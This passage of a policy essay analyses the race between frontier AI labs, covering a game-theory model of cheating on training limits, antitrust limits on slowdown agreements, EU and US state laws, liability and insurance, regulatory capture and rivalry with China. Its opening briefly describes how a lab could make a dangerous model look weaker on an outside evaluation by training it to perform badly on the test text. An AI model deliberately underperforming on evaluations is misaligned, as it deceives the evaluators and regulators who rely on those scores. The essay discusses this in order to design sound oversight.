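An outside evaluator could solve the second problem by running every lab's model on the same secret text. The evaluator would have to measure loss per character, since labs divide text into fragments differently. It would also have to check for deliberately low scores. Companies normally want their models to score well, but under a limit they would have a reason to make a dangerous model look worse than it is, for example by training it to do badly on the kind of text in the test.

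The evaluators Amodei proposes would be better placed to notice this than someone who sees only the final score. ABC News reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They could compare the chips a lab has with the training it reports and ask what the rest are used for. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. They might still miss a secret project in another company's data centre.

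In Gan's model, no lab gains on the others if all three obey a common rule, but a lab that cheats and secretly gets a year ahead raises its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 55 percent. Because the prize is worth three times the rest of the company, this adds about a third to the company's expected value, before counting the extra danger. If the lab had an even chance of being caught and kept its lead either way, it would take a fine of about two thirds of the company's value to deter it. If the regulator could stop the training run, and so take away the lead, a much smaller fine would be enough.

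### Is an agreement to slow down legal?

A company may always slow down on its own, but agreeing with competitors to slow down together carries legal risk. American antitrust law prohibits some agreements outright, such as price fixing. Courts judge many others under a *rule of reason*, weighing their harm to competition against their benefits.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists four concerns about cooperation between labs: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and sharing sensitive commercial information. Joint safety tests and reports of accidents can avoid all four. An agreement to hold back better models is harder to defend because it restricts what customers can buy, which is what subscribers allege in their lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

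Safety cooperation has a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that companies could share information about cyberattacks under antitrust law, because such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommends a similar statement for AI. American law also subjects qualifying joint research and standards projects to the rule of reason. If companies notify the government of these projects in advance, they risk having to pay only for the actual damage they cause, instead of three times that amount.

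A *safe harbour* would go further by listing in advance what companies may agree on. It might protect an agreement on a training limit if the limit is public, open to every developer, supervised by a regulator, and set to expire unless renewed. It wouldn't cover discussions of prices, customers or ordinary release dates. In the first section's table, a safe harbour raises the payoff when both companies cooperate, because neither has to fear a lawsuit, but it doesn't punish a company that breaks the agreement.

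Felstead argues that even unfounded fear of antitrust action may deter useful cooperation. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance in 2024. But a company can also use the law as an excuse. ABC News reports that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. Kaplan describes labs adopting Pachocki's limits "individually", which looks less like an agreement, though a court might still treat coordinated promises as an agreement. If Congress set the limits, companies would be obeying a law and most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

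### What laws require so far

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that apply to developers of the most capable models.

| | Which models | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training calculations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect models from theft | 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
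| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶, with the fullest duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

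None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. They mainly make companies' safety work more visible and set a minimum that rivals must also meet. California's $1 million fine is less than one day's gain for the company in the earlier example, which earns an extra $10 million a week from its lead. A European fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover, or almost three years' gain at the same rate. The European Commission can also ask a company to withdraw a model.

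If most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, as McCandlish's disclosure suggests, the state laws might not cover some of the most capable models in existence. California also counts later training, which may bring some of them over the threshold. The European threshold is ten times lower, so it is more likely to cover them.

The US Congress had passed no comparable law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory tests of the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, which would go beyond Trump's executive order on AI. In September, senators from both parties were preparing an AI safety bill, according to Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and ban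 the most advanced AI.

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have called for a bill, but Trump may oppose it. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic.

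Mandatory testing doesn't necessarily slow releases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. Companies would therefore have to wait for the evaluation only if CAISI could keep up. If five labs each released a flagship model every 38 days, CAISI would have to test about 48 models a year. A team that needed four weeks per model could test 13 a year, so CAISI would need four teams.

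### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company count harm that it would otherwise ignore. In Gan's less dangerous scenario, full speed carries a 25 percent probability of disaster. The figures imply that the risk would be about 8 percent if each lab counted all the danger its research adds to the industry, even though the labs would still be competing for the prize. In the more dangerous scenario, the same change would leave a risk of 33 percent.

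Because courts can't collect more than a company has, liability is better suited to serious accidents that companies survive than to the worst disasters. Even then, a court has to decide what proper care would have been. Brookings points to medicine, where the profession's own standards help courts decide whether a doctor was negligent. The standards companies write under the White House accord could serve the same purpose. That would make the accord more than a moral commitment, but it would also give them a reason to write undemanding standards.

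Compulsory insurance could extend liability beyond a company's own assets. In the earlier example, a company with $20 billion in assets wouldn't pay $70 million for a precaution that saved it only $60 million. Now the law makes it buy another $10 billion of cover. If the insurer can see that the company has taken the precaution, the chance of a claim falls from 0.4 to 0.1 percent and a fair premium falls by $30 million. The precaution then saves the company $90 million, so the company takes it. Embedded evaluators could tell insurers whether a company has taken such precautions.

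### Fewer developers, or a public one

In Gan's scenario, the risk of disaster is 53 percent with two racing labs and 75 percent with three. A merger that left two labs might not reduce the risk as much, because each lab in the scenario has the same computing power whether there are two or three, whereas a merged company would have twice as much and could do research faster. It could also charge customers more. According to OpenAI's essay, commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and a merger would weaken both benefits.

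Making a lead less valuable would lower the risk about as much as removing a competitor. Gan calculates that the risk would be 49 percent if arriving early improved a lab's odds only half as strongly. Governments might help by making it easier for customers to switch suppliers, or by promising large contracts to every company that passes certain tests by a fixed date. Either policy would reduce the penalty for arriving a few weeks late, but not the advantage a company gains by using a stronger model in its own research.

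A cautious public developer could help if private companies believed it would put safety first and slowed down in response. Otherwise it would be one more competitor. OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Such a promise would remove a competitor at the most dangerous stage. But OpenAI would decide whether the other project qualified, when it had the most to lose by saying yes.

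### Safety rule or protection for incumbents?

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind supported the general direction of Amodei's September essay on the day he published it. Sacks suspected *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election stunt (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

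Failing this test wouldn't show that the companies were insincere. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that wants everyone to slow down still loses if it slows down alone. Passing would be better evidence of sincerity, because restraint puts a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", but it hasn't said how large that cost was.

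The suspicion is reasonable, though, because a rule can reduce danger and still favour established companies. One sign of this is a heavier burden on small competitors. If an application for approval costs $20 million, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. A rule aimed at danger would exempt small companies whose models aren't dangerous but still cover a small company with a very capable one. If the government paid for the tests, the fixed cost would matter less. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, setting up government tests could also be faster than building a private testing industry.

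The form of a limit also matters, because a ceiling on capability favours the followers while a speed limit favours the leader. Suppose one company is six months ahead. If a ceiling stops it at its current level, its rivals draw level six months later. If every company instead has to work at half speed, the rivals need twelve months to cover the same distance. Anthropic, whose model ranked first on one widely used index in early December, proposes speed limits, and OpenAI proposes ceilings. Each proposal suits the company that made it, but the lead changes so often that neither can be sure which it will prefer next year.

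Who writes and enforces the rule also matters. Brookings describes two American bodies in which an industry writes its own standards under government supervision: FINRA for stockbrokers and NERC for the power grid. This draws on the companies' knowledge, and the government can step in if the standards are too weak or keep competitors out. No such supervisor attended the meetings of the German carmakers that colluded over diesel exhaust. The regular meetings under the White House accord would be easier to trust if a regulator attended and published what the companies agreed.

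### Rivals outside the agreement

Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Suppose their companies are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *f* of their former speed, while Chinese companies continue as before. The lead is gone after *L*/(1 − *f*) months.

| Speed after slowing down | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 15 months | 30 months |
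| 50 percent | 6 months | 12 months |
| Complete pause | 3 months | 6 months |

The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public models in early December. The real lead may be longer, because American labs have stronger unreleased models. 机器之心 counts three such models at Anthropic alone, from August, September and November. The calculation also assumes that Chinese companies make progress independently. If they partly copy American models, their progress will slow when American progress does.

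The first reactions from the American and Chinese governments were hostile. TechRadar's feature on the calls for a slowdown, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep the American lead. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, so China had little reason to see his plan as neutral.

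The two governments nevertheless began to talk. Around Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps in his November essay. A hotline can keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit AI development.

Amodei describes several levels of agreement with China. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both sides to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. It would be harder to verify than a missile cap, because inspectors can count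 missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing.

Open weights raise a further problem, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Limiting the leading labs delays public access to a dangerous ability but doesn't prevent it permanently. The delay is still valuable if people use the time, for example to repair software such a model could attack.

### What the public loses by waiting

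Slower development also delays benefits such as new medical treatments, and people who would have been cured in the meantime lose those benefits for good. Gan's common rule doesn't account for these losses.

To account for the public's interests, one can compare the expected harm from a delay with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose advanced AI would save two million lives a year and a disaster would kill 500 million people. Two million people would then die because of a year's delay, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points. In Gan's dangerous scenario, the first year of delay lowers it by 28 points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. But if the probability of disaster at full speed were only 1 percent and a year of safety work removed a third of it, the reduction would be about 0.33 points, and the delay would lead to more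 deaths than it prevented.

In Gan's scenario, the early months of delay also lower the probability the most, by an average of 2.3 percentage points a month for the first 12 months and about one point a month for the next 39. An argument for waiting one year therefore doesn't by itself justify waiting five.

A slowdown doesn't always keep useful AI from people. A limit on research frees computing power for serving customers, so people might get more of the AI that already exists while they wait for something better. A few weeks of tests before a release delay better AI much less than a limit on all frontier development.

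Finally, delay helps only if safety improves in the meantime. Pachocki's plan therefore ends each wait when companies reach a milestone in monitoring, but if nobody can reach the milestone, the wait would be permanent. A fixed end date avoids that, though the wait may end before the safety work is done.
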